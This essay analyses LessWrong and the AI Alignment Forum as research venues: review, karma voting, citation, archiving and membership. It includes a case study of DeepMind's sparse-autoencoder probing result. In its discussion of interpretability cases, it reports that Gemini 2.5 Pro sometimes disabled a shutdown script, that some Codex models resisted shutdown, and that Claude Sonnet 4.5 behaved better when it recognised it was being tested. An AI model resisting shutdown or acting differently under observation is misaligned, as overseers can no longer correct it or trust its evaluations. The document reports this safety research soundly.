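# Forum Posts as Research Publications on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

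## The two forums and the jobs of a scholarly journal

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. LessWrong dates from 2009 and is open to the public. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a smaller site for specialists, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Much alignment research first appears as a long post on these sites, and some is never published anywhere else.

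A research post on either forum goes up without an editor first sending it to outside referees. Readers then vote on it and debate it, and moderators choose some posts for prominent display. Once a year, in the Annual Review, LessWrong's users vote again on older posts. A journal does several jobs, and a forum may do some of them well and others hardly at all.

### How the forums came about

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky had been making less progress on AI safety than he wanted. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research needs, hoping to find and train more researchers. LessWrong started in February 2009 with his posts from the old blog as its initial material, though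 the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March. Activity fell steadily in 2015 and 2016, so far that some users declared the site dead, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) recounts. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over running and developing the site.

By then some of the more mathematical researchers had their own site. They had been discussing decision theory on a closed email list or posting on LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, helped build the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for them. It opened to the public on 18 March 2015 after several months of private use, as MIRI announced in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). The posts were technical, and an early one was titled "Using modal fixed points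 to formalize logical causality". In *Welcome new contributors* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire set a narrow scope. Self-modifying agents and the abstract properties of goal systems were on topic, while general machine learning, philosophy of mind and existential risk were off topic unless they bore directly on MIRI's research.

That narrowness was one reason for replacing the site three years later. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) described the old forum as hard to maintain, hard for newcomers to enter, and limited to a single approach to alignment when people with different approaches needed to talk to each other. It also said that researchers needed a "semi-private forum". According to the EA Forum, the beta began on 10 July 2018 and the full launch followed on 29 October. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the site as a new hub for technical research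 and emphasized making it easier for new people to start. According to the announcement on MIRI's website, the developers imported the older forum's content and forwarded its web addresses, so links to the 2015 posts still worked.

One team, called Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021, runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. An independent board with representatives of the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions about the Alignment Forum. The two sites share their code and database. Members' posts and comments on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. Only members can comment directly on the Alignment Forum, but a member or administrator can promote a LessWrong post or comment to it. The team estimated the Alignment Forum's membership at 50 to 100 people at launch and gave the same range in 2021.

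One commenter under the beta announcement hated that the arrangement seemed to rank users more explicitly, and asked the developers to at least hide the ranking. Another user in that thread complained about copying mathematical notation out of the editor, explaining that some of these essays would eventually go into actual papers.

### Why a forum and not a journal

The founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet, they thought a forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", giving the field a better chance of developing good standards and methods. They also had a coordination problem in mind, since alignment researchers worked at many organisations on quite different approaches, and the existing blogs and websites were not set up for discussion among the few dozen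 people who knew the field.

The team restated the case in the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which lists immediate publication, easy sharing by link and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with peer review, among the advantages over a journal. The team deliberately set a conversational bar for contributions, welcoming anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. In a survey during the beta, 34 invitees rated on a five-point scale how often they would like to see different kinds of writing. New theoretical work scored 4.4, new machine-learning work scored 4.2, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions, for which journals have little room, scored 4.1.

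The claim that the forum is "faster" is easy to accept, since a member's post is public as soon as its author submits it. The founders offered no measurement to support the claim that it is also "more comprehensive." According to the FAQ, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by 2021, or roughly four and a half comments per post. A journal often relies on two or three referees, so the forum compares reasonably well on numbers alone. But a referee has agreed to read the whole paper and report on it, while a comment may be a question about one paragraph or a word of thanks. The average also doesn't show how many posts received no comments. These figures show that the forum produces a fair amount of review, but not whether that review is more thorough than a journal's.

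The aim of letting newcomers in has somewhat better support, though it comes from an interested party. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in its December 2025 fundraising post that in 2017 learning the field from public material was either impossible or took more than 200 hours, because the ideas were shared in private conversations with a few core researchers. By 2020, it estimated, many people could get a workable introduction by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts. Lightcone also quoted Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

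Others in the field have since decided that it needs a journal after all, and have announced one in *An Alignment Journal*.

### The usual path of a paper

In most sciences, researchers first write up their work as a manuscript. They may post it on a public server such as arXiv, which physicists and others have used since 1991. A public paper that has not gone through peer review is called a preprint. The researchers then submit the manuscript to a journal, which records the date of receipt. An editor decides whether it deserves a closer look and, if so, picks a few experts in the subject as referees. The referees report on the paper's faults, the researchers revise it, sometimes more than once, and the editor accepts or rejects it. Peer review here means this assessment by chosen experts before a venue accepts the work. After acceptance, the publisher issues the article, indexes and search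 tools help readers find it, and libraries keep it.

Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, drew this path as a chain that runs from the author through the publisher and the reviewer to the university and the reader. They also discussed a shorter chain, then a proposal, in which authors put work on the web and any reviewer can choose to comment on it. Their main worry was who would choose the reviewer, because they argued that the author should not and the reader cannot.

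LessWrong and the Alignment Forum largely follow the shorter chain, and they address that worry by relying on reviewers who volunteer. These reviewers assess the work after it is public, a practice called post-publication review. The Alignment Forum does screen submissions from non-members before accepting them, which may take a few days, but apart from that nobody is obliged to read what is submitted or posted.

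### Four jobs

Roosendaal and Geurts had set out the standard division of a journal's work five years before, in a 1997 conference paper called *Forces and Functions in Scientific Communication*. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Scholarly Communication*, give short definitions of its parts:

- Registration allows an author to claim to have found something first.
- Certification establishes that the claim is valid.
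- Awareness keeps researchers informed of new claims and findings.
- Archiving preserves the record over time.

They credit the 1997 paper with a fifth job, rewarding researchers for what they publish, although Roosendaal and colleagues list only four in their later account. In the print era, a single journal did all of these jobs except archiving, which libraries around the world did by keeping copies. The journal registered a claim by recording the date of receipt, certified it through referees and distributed it in the printed issue.

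On a digital network, different organisations can do the different jobs of a journal, as arXiv showed early on. Van de Sompel (2000) judged that a preprint fully provided registration and awareness but no certification, archiving or reward. Four years later, he and his co-authors credited arXiv with a basic form of certification, because it asks established researchers to endorse new submitters and has volunteers filter submissions, and with archiving, because it keeps copies on separately controlled mirror sites. For more thorough certification, arXiv relied on the journals that later published many of the same manuscripts.

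The forums do some of a journal's jobs better than others. Registration is nearly automatic, since a post goes up at once with a date and under its author's account. The founders cared most about awareness, and a single hub that the field's specialists already visit is a good way to provide it, though those readers have limited time. During the beta, participants in a MIRI summer programme spent a day writing up their ideas and posted them all together. Several users replied that it was too much to digest, and one pointed out that each post would have received more discussion if they had been spaced out.

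Forum posts depend on a single organisation and its donors to preserve them, unlike a journal article held by a hundred libraries. The team hoped in 2021 that the Alignment Forum would become "the archive and library of the field". In December 2025 Lightcone warned that it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the coming year. It promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content if that happened, but did not say where. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised by June 2026, against a goal of $2 million.

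### Certification, and the five questions inside it

Certification is the hard case, partly because the people who defined it disagree about how much it guarantees. Van de Sompel and colleagues say it establishes validity. Roosendaal and colleagues claim much less. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that to accept a scientific statement is to regard it as worth further criticism, with no guarantee that it is true, now or later. They also borrow Alan Gross's idea, from his work on the rhetoric of science, that peer review is a negotiation over how strong a claim the author may make. The author negotiates with the scientific community, which the editorial board represents. The outcome has meaning because of the journal's reputation, which lets readers know whose standards the paper met.

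By that account, a forum can certify work as long as readers know whose standards are being applied. The Alignment Forum's selective membership is its closest equivalent to an editorial board's reputation. LessWrong's general readership is a much vaguer guide to the standards behind a judgment.

Roosendaal and colleagues were nonetheless sceptical of what they called the reader system, where acceptance comes from readers after publication. They expected that readers and libraries would not pay in advance for work of unknown quality, so authors or their institutions would have to. They also expected more publications of lower quality, and a need for new filters outside the control of an editorial board. They thought some authors would stay away for fear of open rejection. They argued that faster publication tends to weaken certification. The founders hoped for nearly the opposite, that a forum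 would review work both faster and better.

Some of this holds up well. The forums do depend on outside money, though it comes from donors, and on new filters, chiefly votes. Lightcone reported in 2025 that the volume of new content on LessWrong had more than tripled, much of it in breach of the site's policy on AI-generated text. The cause was easily produced machine writing, which nobody was considering in 2002. The increase is therefore weak evidence against reader systems as such, and journals receive machine-written manuscripts too. Roosendaal and colleagues also saw that digital publishing lets authors easily release raw results and data alongside their conclusions. This favours the forums, because it gives anyone checking the work more to examine.

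"Valid" and "worth criticising" are both too coarse for judging a particular post. A reader who asks whether a piece of research has passed review may want to know any of five things:

1. Is it correct? The proof has no gap, or the data support the conclusion.
2. Is it new? Nobody has published the same result before, perhaps under another name or in another field.
3. Can others reproduce it? Someone else who follows the description, with the same code and data where there are any, gets the same result.
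4. Does it matter? If the claim is true, other researchers should change what they believe or what they work on.
5. Does the author answer for it? A person believes what the text reports, knows how the result came about and can reply when a reader asks.

The answers can differ in almost any combination. A correct proof may repeat a theorem that statisticians have known for decades. An experiment can reproduce perfectly and still mislead because the second team ran the same code with the same bug. A post whose argument fails at the second step can still raise a question that the field works on for years, and its readers may be right to value it.

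Different kinds of review also suit different questions. Checking correctness requires going through the argument line by line, and a single competent reader can be enough. Judging novelty requires wide knowledge of earlier work, which is a weak point for any group whose members mostly read each other. Reproducing a result takes time and often money, and referees seldom attempt it. Importance is often clearer after a few years than in the week of publication. A rating of "quality" by many readers combines all of these into one number, so a later reader can't tell from a high rating which questions the voters had in mind.

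The fifth question used to need little attention. Journals take submissions from named authors, usually with an institution behind them, and a long technical text on any website was some evidence that a person had thought the matter through. Text that a person stands behind in this way is testimony. Language models now produce fluent technical prose in quantity, so the length and polish of a post are no longer much evidence that a person stands behind it.

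## What a research post contains, and how it is credited and kept

A research post on the forums has no set length or structure, and its authors decide when it is finished. Still, most posts fall into a few kinds. Nearly every kind has recent examples from interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer.

- A conceptual argument makes a case for how to think about a problem or what to work on. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, urged other researchers to test their work on practical tasks. The team works at Google DeepMind and published the post on 1 December.
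- A research agenda sets out problems that the authors want people to work on. The same team posted one that day as a companion piece, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)
- An informal experiment report gives results without the full apparatus of a paper. In 2023, participants in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, compared several ways of finding a concept inside a model in *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*.
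- A negative result reports that something did not work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, posted *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* in 2025.
- A literature survey maps what others have done. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, posted on 17 December 2025, sorts the field into research agendas and gives each one a list of outputs, some names and an estimate of how many people work on it.
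- A linkpost points to work published elsewhere and opens a comment thread on it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) accompanies a paper, summarising its results and adding the researchers' opinions.

### How authors signal confidence

Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a line in which the author says how confident they are and how much work went into the text. A typical one might read "sure of the experiment, guessing about the cause". Journal articles have no such line, because acceptance by the journal is supposed to be a sign of reliability. Smith and colleagues don't use the label, but they give similar information in their opening sentence, where they call the piece a list of snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". Nobody checks these statements, so their accuracy depends on how well authors judge their own work.

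Forum writers also often put numbers on their beliefs. In a comment under the negative-results post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks guessed that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He suspected that the DeepMind team put the share near 100%. He hadn't calculated his figure, but it made clear where the two sides differed. Under *A Pragmatic Vision*, Rohin Shah was surprised that another commenter put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%, and he listed his reasons for having thought that person was much more pessimistic.

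Authors can group related posts into a sequence, which readers can follow in order. The sequence *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* contains a summary and a full version of the DeepMind team's first update, a job advertisement, and the negative-results post.

### A negative result from DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items latents and hope that each one matches a concept a person would recognise. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs could help with a task people already cared about. They chose to test SAEs on detecting prompts that ask for something harmful.

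The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's activity. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because with only a few meaningful concepts to use, it would be less likely to learn accidental features of its training data.

They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. The team also added prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

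The linear probe's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes that used around 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

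The team also checked whether the SAEs were losing information by comparing a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity with one trained on the original activity. The probe on the reconstruction performed worse by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones.

The SAEs did help in one way. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data, which helped the linear probe too. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison somewhat against SAEs.

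The post's larger claim was that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. The team said the probing results alone would not have justified changing course, and they also relied on other groups' negative results in probing, removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour. Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might fail the probing test, because the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Smith and colleagues partly concede this in the post, writing that they had become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win. The experiment is good evidence about one task on one model, but the larger claim depends much more on the other work. Some later results point the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial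 test with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

Besides its negative finding, the post contained a decision about the team's priorities, advice to the field and some half-tested ideas, which would have been hard to fit into a conference paper. The finding alone could have gone through peer review. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper with a similar finding, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

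One of those ideas concerned latents that fire on a large share of all text and often seem to mean nothing. The usual training penalty adds up how often each latent fires, so it depends only on the average. Two latents that each fire on 10% of the text receive the same total penalty as one that fires on 20% and another that never fires. The team replaced this penalty with λ Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀), where ωᵢ is how often latent i fires, ω₀ sets the frequency at which the added term becomes significant, and λ scales the whole penalty. With ω₀ at 10% and λ at 1, the first pair's penalty is 0.4 and the second pair's is 0.6, so training now discourages latents that fire constantly.

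The change removed most of these latents but slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy. The team was unsure whether it was an improvement, because it might just split one meaningless latent into several rarer ones, and they had not tested it on practical tasks. They said in the comments that they would probably have checked it further if they were continuing to work on SAEs, but thought it better to release the idea than not. A paper would have required those checks, but the team was leaving the subject and had little reason to do them.

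The looser format can leave readers to reconcile apparent discrepancies themselves. According to the summary, the probes needed about 20 latents to fit the training set, but according to the main text, five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. The two statements may be compatible, but a referee would probably have asked the team to explain how.

### A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability

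Later that year, many of the same people generalised the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision*. They had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They recommended choosing a long-term safety goal, then finding a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows progress towards that goal. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first and building new ones only when those fail.

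Most of their evidence is cases. In the leading one, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour on its alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. A team led by Jack Lindsey partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

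In another case, the DeepMind team looked into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. In a footnote, they add that Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

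These cases support the advice about simple methods better than the advice about proxy tasks. Lindsey's team started out curious about what steering the model would do. *A Pragmatic Vision* reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The DeepMind team also chose the cases, and said its real reason for believing in the approach was its experience across many projects. Readers can't inspect most of that experience, so the post is valuable mainly as the testimony of an experienced team.

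A post suits this kind of claim, since no single experiment could settle how other researchers should spend their time. The team explained which of its beliefs the argument depends on and answered objections. One heading is "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", and the answer begins "Maybe?". Discussion also started quickly, whereas conference review usually takes months. Nanda gave a talk about the two new posts, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after he published them, and by 5 December the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* had linked to the first.

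The post also had some review before publication. The team thanked 16 people for comments on drafts, far more than a journal normally asks to referee a paper. But the team picked these readers itself, and nobody else can see what they objected to or whether the team dealt with it.

### Dates, names and citations

The forums record the time of publication to the minute. The DeepMind team's research agenda, for example, went up at 13:05 UTC on 1 December 2025. The timestamp shows who posted first, though it doesn't date a sentence the author added later. It also does little to get early work noticed. In a comment on the DeepMind negative-results post, a MATS researcher from 2023 wrote that their group had already found that linear probes classify well but mostly pick up accidental correlations. The results had otherwise appeared only as one figure in a larger paper on representation engineering,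 and the researcher thought a separate paper might have helped.

Credit also depends on names, and the forums let people write under any username. The *Shallow Review* credits *A Pragmatic Vision* to "Neel Nanda", "bilalchughtai" and "CallumMcDougall". The last two are easy to match to real names, but someone citing a pseudonymous post may have no real name to give. A pseudonymous author can still answer questions and build a reputation under the pseudonym.

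Credit can be wrong even when a post uses real names. The text of the negative-results post lists Smith and Rajamanoharan first, as equal contributors, and Nanda last, but LessWrong's podcast announces the post as the work of Nanda, Smith and colleagues. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most work, so a citation tool that copied the podcast's order would wrongly give Nanda the lead credit.

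Forum authors cite each other through links. Beneath each post, the site lists the other posts that link to it, called "pingbacks". *A Pragmatic Vision* had 13, the latest from late January 2026. Pingbacks are useful for finding replies to a post, but their number is a poor measure of its influence. Two works on this list appear twice, another entry is the team's own companion piece, and a self-study journal counts as much as a research report. The list includes posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum but misses criticism published elsewhere, such as Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which appeared on a personal blog.

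Academic papers can cite a post like any other web page, but the forums have done little to make this easier. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* criticized both sites for lacking an easy way to generate a citation, which the mathematics site MathOverflow has. Nanda replied that a button for this would be mildly useful, but that getting posts into Google Scholar, which many researchers use to find papers and count citations, mattered more. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, explained that he had got his own website indexed by adding a few hidden tags to each page with the title, author and date, though he still has to merge duplicate records by hand.

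Duplicates would be a bigger problem for the forums, because the same text often has several addresses. *A Pragmatic Vision* is on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same posts. The EA Forum version gives a summary and links to the full text. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, one commenter doubted that LessWrong as a whole could meet Google Scholar's requirements but thought the Alignment Forum might.

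In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer said that policy reports neglect forum research partly because the forum has no citation tool, but gave no data to support this. A site maintainer replied that they would accept a citation tool if someone wrote the code, but did not know how to request a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to a document after its web address changes. Another participant thought DOIs were unimportant because a citation needs only a title, a link and the authors' names. Those are enough when the citation is written, but whether the link still works years later depends on whoever runs the site.

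A citation must also make clear what sort of source the post is. When a student asked how to justify using LessWrong in a dissertation, the reply in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* compared some posts to primary sources and others to news reports, textbook chapters or papers without peer review. This seems right, since a post can be excellent evidence of what DeepMind's team decided but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders don't work.

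### Editing and permanence

A journal article has a version of record, a fixed text that the publisher treats as definitive. If the authors find a mistake, the journal usually prints a separate correction. Forum authors can change the text itself, which helps when a reader spots an error an hour after publication, but they don't always make needed changes. In July 2026, more than a year after it was published, the negative-results post still contained two "TODO" notes, one of them for a missing link.

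Careful writers label their edits. In the debate under *A Pragmatic Vision*, one commenter wrote that "almost the entire field" was pursuing the wrong goal. He later softened this to "most of the field" and marked the change with the word "EDIT". People had already replied, and without the label, some of them might have seemed to be attacking something he never wrote. Labelling is voluntary, so a reader can't know how many unlabelled changes there have been.

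A public history of revisions would solve most of this. The EA Forum has one for its wiki entries. Its entry on the Alignment Forum, for example, went through ten numbered versions between December 2020 and March 2022, each with a date and an editor's name. It is unclear whether readers can always see the old versions of ordinary research posts, or what remains at the address if an author withdraws one. The title of a collection can also change. By June 2026 the DeepMind team's sequence had become *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, without "Mech" (for "mechanistic"), so a reader who searched for the exact old title might miss it.

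Other copies offer some protection. LessWrong's podcast includes readings of every post that the moderators select for prominent display, along with other popular ones. A recording doesn't change when the author edits the post, but it is a poor substitute for a technical text. The negative-results post, for example, contains 31 pieces of mathematical notation, and its recording comes with a warning that it may be hard to follow. One user has built *LessWrong/EAF Power Reader and User Archive (userscript)*, a browser tool that can save and search everything a person has written on the forums. No library has promised to keep any of these copies.

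For an informal experiment or a statement of a team's plans, being able to correct the text is probably worth losing a fixed version, since readers mostly want the authors' current view. A fixed version matters more once other researchers build on a result, because they need to know exactly which claims the post contained when they relied on it. Authors can still make corrections if the old versions remain available. arXiv keeps them when a paper is replaced and gives each version its own number, so a citation can name the version its author read.

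## Who may post, and how votes and curation decide what is read

On LessWrong, normally only newcomers have to wait for approval before their posts appear. How many people see a post then depends on votes and on the choices of a small group of moderators and Alignment Forum members.

### A newcomer's first submission

A LessWrong moderator reads the first post or comment from every new account before it goes live. The moderators had long been unsure whether to publish weak first posts and let readers vote them down, which wasted readers' time and put downvoted posts in search results. The alternative was to reject them out of sight, but then the decision rested with a few people who often disagreed, and nobody outside could check their judgement. In 2023 they chose to reject posts publicly, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* announced a page that lists the rejected posts and comments, usually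 with a reason, so anyone can look for good work among them.

The moderator ticks one or more standard reasons, and the author gets a longer explanation of each. The reasons include beginner-level material about AI, muddled thinking, an opening that doesn't make the point clear, and a blog post aimed at another audience. A moderator may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but moderators screen posts quickly and don't review them as a referee would. One moderator explained that they couldn't judge a newcomer's fiction from the first few paragraphs and had no time to read the rest, and a fifty-page proof would presumably be treated the same way.

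Another standard reason is failure to address earlier discussion that much of LessWrong's audience already knows. This is the closest the process comes to checking novelty, and it mostly tests whether the writer knows the site's own literature. A researcher who knows the journals could fail it because they have never read LessWrong, and it could miss an old result from statistics that a writer has unknowingly repeated.

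The standard the team enforces also depends on how many new people are showing up, as it wrote in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023). It was dealing with a large influx at the time, and in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* it told users to expect heavier moderation, especially of newer accounts. It also planned to require users to have a little karma, probably between 1 and 10 points, before they could vote. Because the standard rises when more new people arrive, a rejection in a busy month is weaker evidence against a post than one in a quiet month.

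There seems to be no published rejection rate. Someone could count the rejections in the public log, but they would also need the number of first submissions to calculate a rate.

After moderators approve an account, its posts usually go live immediately, but since March 2026 an automatic check for machine-written text can stop them.

### Placement and votes

The moderators also sort each new post. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, a post can go on the "Frontpage" if it is broadly relevant to the site's interests, will still matter in a few years and tries to explain more than to persuade. Everything else stays a "personal blogpost", which the homepage's list of latest posts leaves out unless the reader ticks a box. A post urging other researchers to change direction fits the Frontpage criteria less easily than an experiment report does, since much of its purpose is to persuade.

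According to the FAQ, readers should upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a reader can reasonably upvote a post whose conclusion they reject. Each vote changes the post's karma, and a user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written.

The weight of a vote depends on the voter's karma. In April 2025 the help page by jimrandomh and others gave an ordinary vote a weight of one point, or two if the voter had at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which the user casts by holding the button down, had the following weights:

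| Voter's karma, at least | Strong vote | Voter's karma, at least | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The scale is roughly logarithmic. From 100 karma upwards, having ten times as much karma adds three to five points to a strong vote.

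Suppose two posts go up at the same time. Four users with 10,000 karma each strongly upvote the first, which gives it 4 × 9 = 36 points. Thirty users with 50 karma each give the second an ordinary upvote, for 30 points. The first post ranks higher, although more than seven times as many people upvoted the second. The order would reverse if the four had cast ordinary votes, for 8 points, or if the thirty had all cast strong votes, for 60. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on how freely each group uses the strong vote, which the site leaves to voters' restraint. The site forbids mass voting and voting from fake accounts, and moderators can reverse an offender's past votes.

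A post's karma and age determine its position in the list of latest posts. According to the FAQ, LessWrong uses the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site. People usually write that formula as (p − 1)/(t + 2)^g, where p is the post's points, t is its age in hours and g controls how fast posts sink. A day-old post needs about 3.25^g times as many points as a six-hour-old one to hold the same position. That is a little over three times if g is 1, and about eight times if g is 1.8, the value people commonly quote for Hacker News. LessWrong may use a different value. In either case, a few heavy votes in the first hours can keep a post visible long enough to collect more, while a technical post that takes a weekend to read may have sunk before its best readers finish it.

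### What karma measures

The FAQ justifies the weighting as a way to give people who have earned the community's trust more influence than those who have just signed up. The weighting also makes it harder for first-time visitors to outvote regular readers when a post becomes popular elsewhere.

The EA Forum also weights votes by karma, and *Revisiting the karma system* argued that this worsens groupthink there because a fairly small group can decide which threads get noticed. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, and was close to getting 6. The post also criticized karma inflation, in which users' votes get heavier as they accumulate karma, so recent posts tend to score higher than older ones of the same quality. Comparisons between the karma of a 2019 post and a 2026 post need to allow for this.

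A further problem for research is that karma is not separated by subject. A user who earned 10,000 karma with essays on everyday reasoning has a nine-point strong vote on a theorem in decision theory. A commenter under the rejected-content announcement imagined a writer whose popular fiction earned enough karma to make up for a stream of bad non-fiction. That writer's votes on other people's work would also carry more weight.

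The Alignment Forum partly solves this with a separate karma score. On its posts, votes from people who can vote on Alignment Forum content change both scores, while everyone else's votes change only the LessWrong score. LessWrong shows the Alignment Forum score beside its own, marked with an omega. The Alignment Forum score better reflects what specialists thought of a post, although it comes from far fewer people.

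Neither score distinguishes "worth reading" from "true". In 2022, LessWrong introduced agreement votes on comments as an experiment, so a reader can upvote a comment for making a good case and still mark it as wrong. The FAQ describes agreement votes only for comments, so a post has only its karma, which pleasant writing may also raise. In 2025, one user noticed that a comment they had written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, while one written unaided in the same thread had 1. Two comments are very weak evidence, but they illustrate how fluency might affect votes.

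Neither the FAQ nor the page on vote weights includes data on how well karma predicts what readers think of a post years later, but the later votes in the Annual Review make it possible to check.

### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

According to the Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, also titled *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum is likely to offer someone membership only once several existing members are excited to see that person's work. Working professionally on alignment, even very well, isn't enough. The standard is this high because any member can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum, so the administrators have to trust a member's judgement of other people's research as well as the quality of the member's own.

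In practice, people have joined the Alignment Forum by becoming known to its members or administrators. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator who had recently approved three or four people listed the expected routes: writing good LessWrong comments that members then promoted, doing alignment work good enough that the administrator recognised the person's name, and attending an event whose attendees the team wanted as members.

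In 2021 a PhD student in interpretability publicly complained about how the Alignment Forum handled outsiders' membership applications, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. He had applied twice in 2020 and again in the following months, and heard nothing. Meanwhile he was writing a long review of interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was a member. When Shen asked a moderator about the applications, the moderator suggested that they post the review on LessWrong and let the team promote it. They posted it from Shen's account instead, which left the student unable to answer comments on it. Shen asked again afterwards and learned that nobody was responsible for admitting members.

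The student accepted that the bar should be high but complained that nobody outside could tell where it was. He worried that academics would take the field less seriously if they could join its discussions only by posting on a website about rationality and hoping that someone noticed. A system that depended so heavily on trust could also look like an "old boys' club".

A moderator apologised and blamed a bug for the missing comment rights, but defended most of the system. The team consulted the form on the website when choosing whom to invite, and had never intended to reply to everyone who filled it in. Before the launch, almost all the researchers it spoke to had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. The moderator compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, which is also hard to get and awarded through an opaque process. Anyone could submit work, however, by posting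 it on LessWrong and asking for it to be promoted, which the moderator considered much easier than publishing in a journal. The moderator thought that giving feedback on every item would take two or three full-time staff.

The student asked whether his record was good enough. The moderator said it currently wasn't, but that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability because much of that work appeared in computer science venues it didn't follow closely. This seems to me the most damaging part of the exchange for the forum's side, because the student doubted whether a small group could recognise good work outside its own circle.

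The moderator had the stronger argument about access for authors. One commenter came to think that the forum was easier to write for than academia, but expected academics to keep thinking the opposite. They had not previously thought of a LessWrong post as a submission because they didn't know that anyone was considering such posts for promotion. Another member wrote that they occasionally promoted comments but had never promoted another person's post, and the moderator confirmed that a few users did almost all of the promoting. A post's absence from the Alignment Forum in those years may therefore mean only that none of those few users had considered it.

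The complaint led to a change. The moderator had argued against a submission queue, saying that authors would put in weeks of work and then resent a refusal, but ended the discussion by proposing one. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly to the Alignment Forum. A submitted post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators decide within three days whether to accept it, partly based on how members respond to it there. If they reject it, they give at least a one-sentence explanation, which the student had suggested as a workable minimum. The standard for membership stayed about as vague as before.

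### Curation

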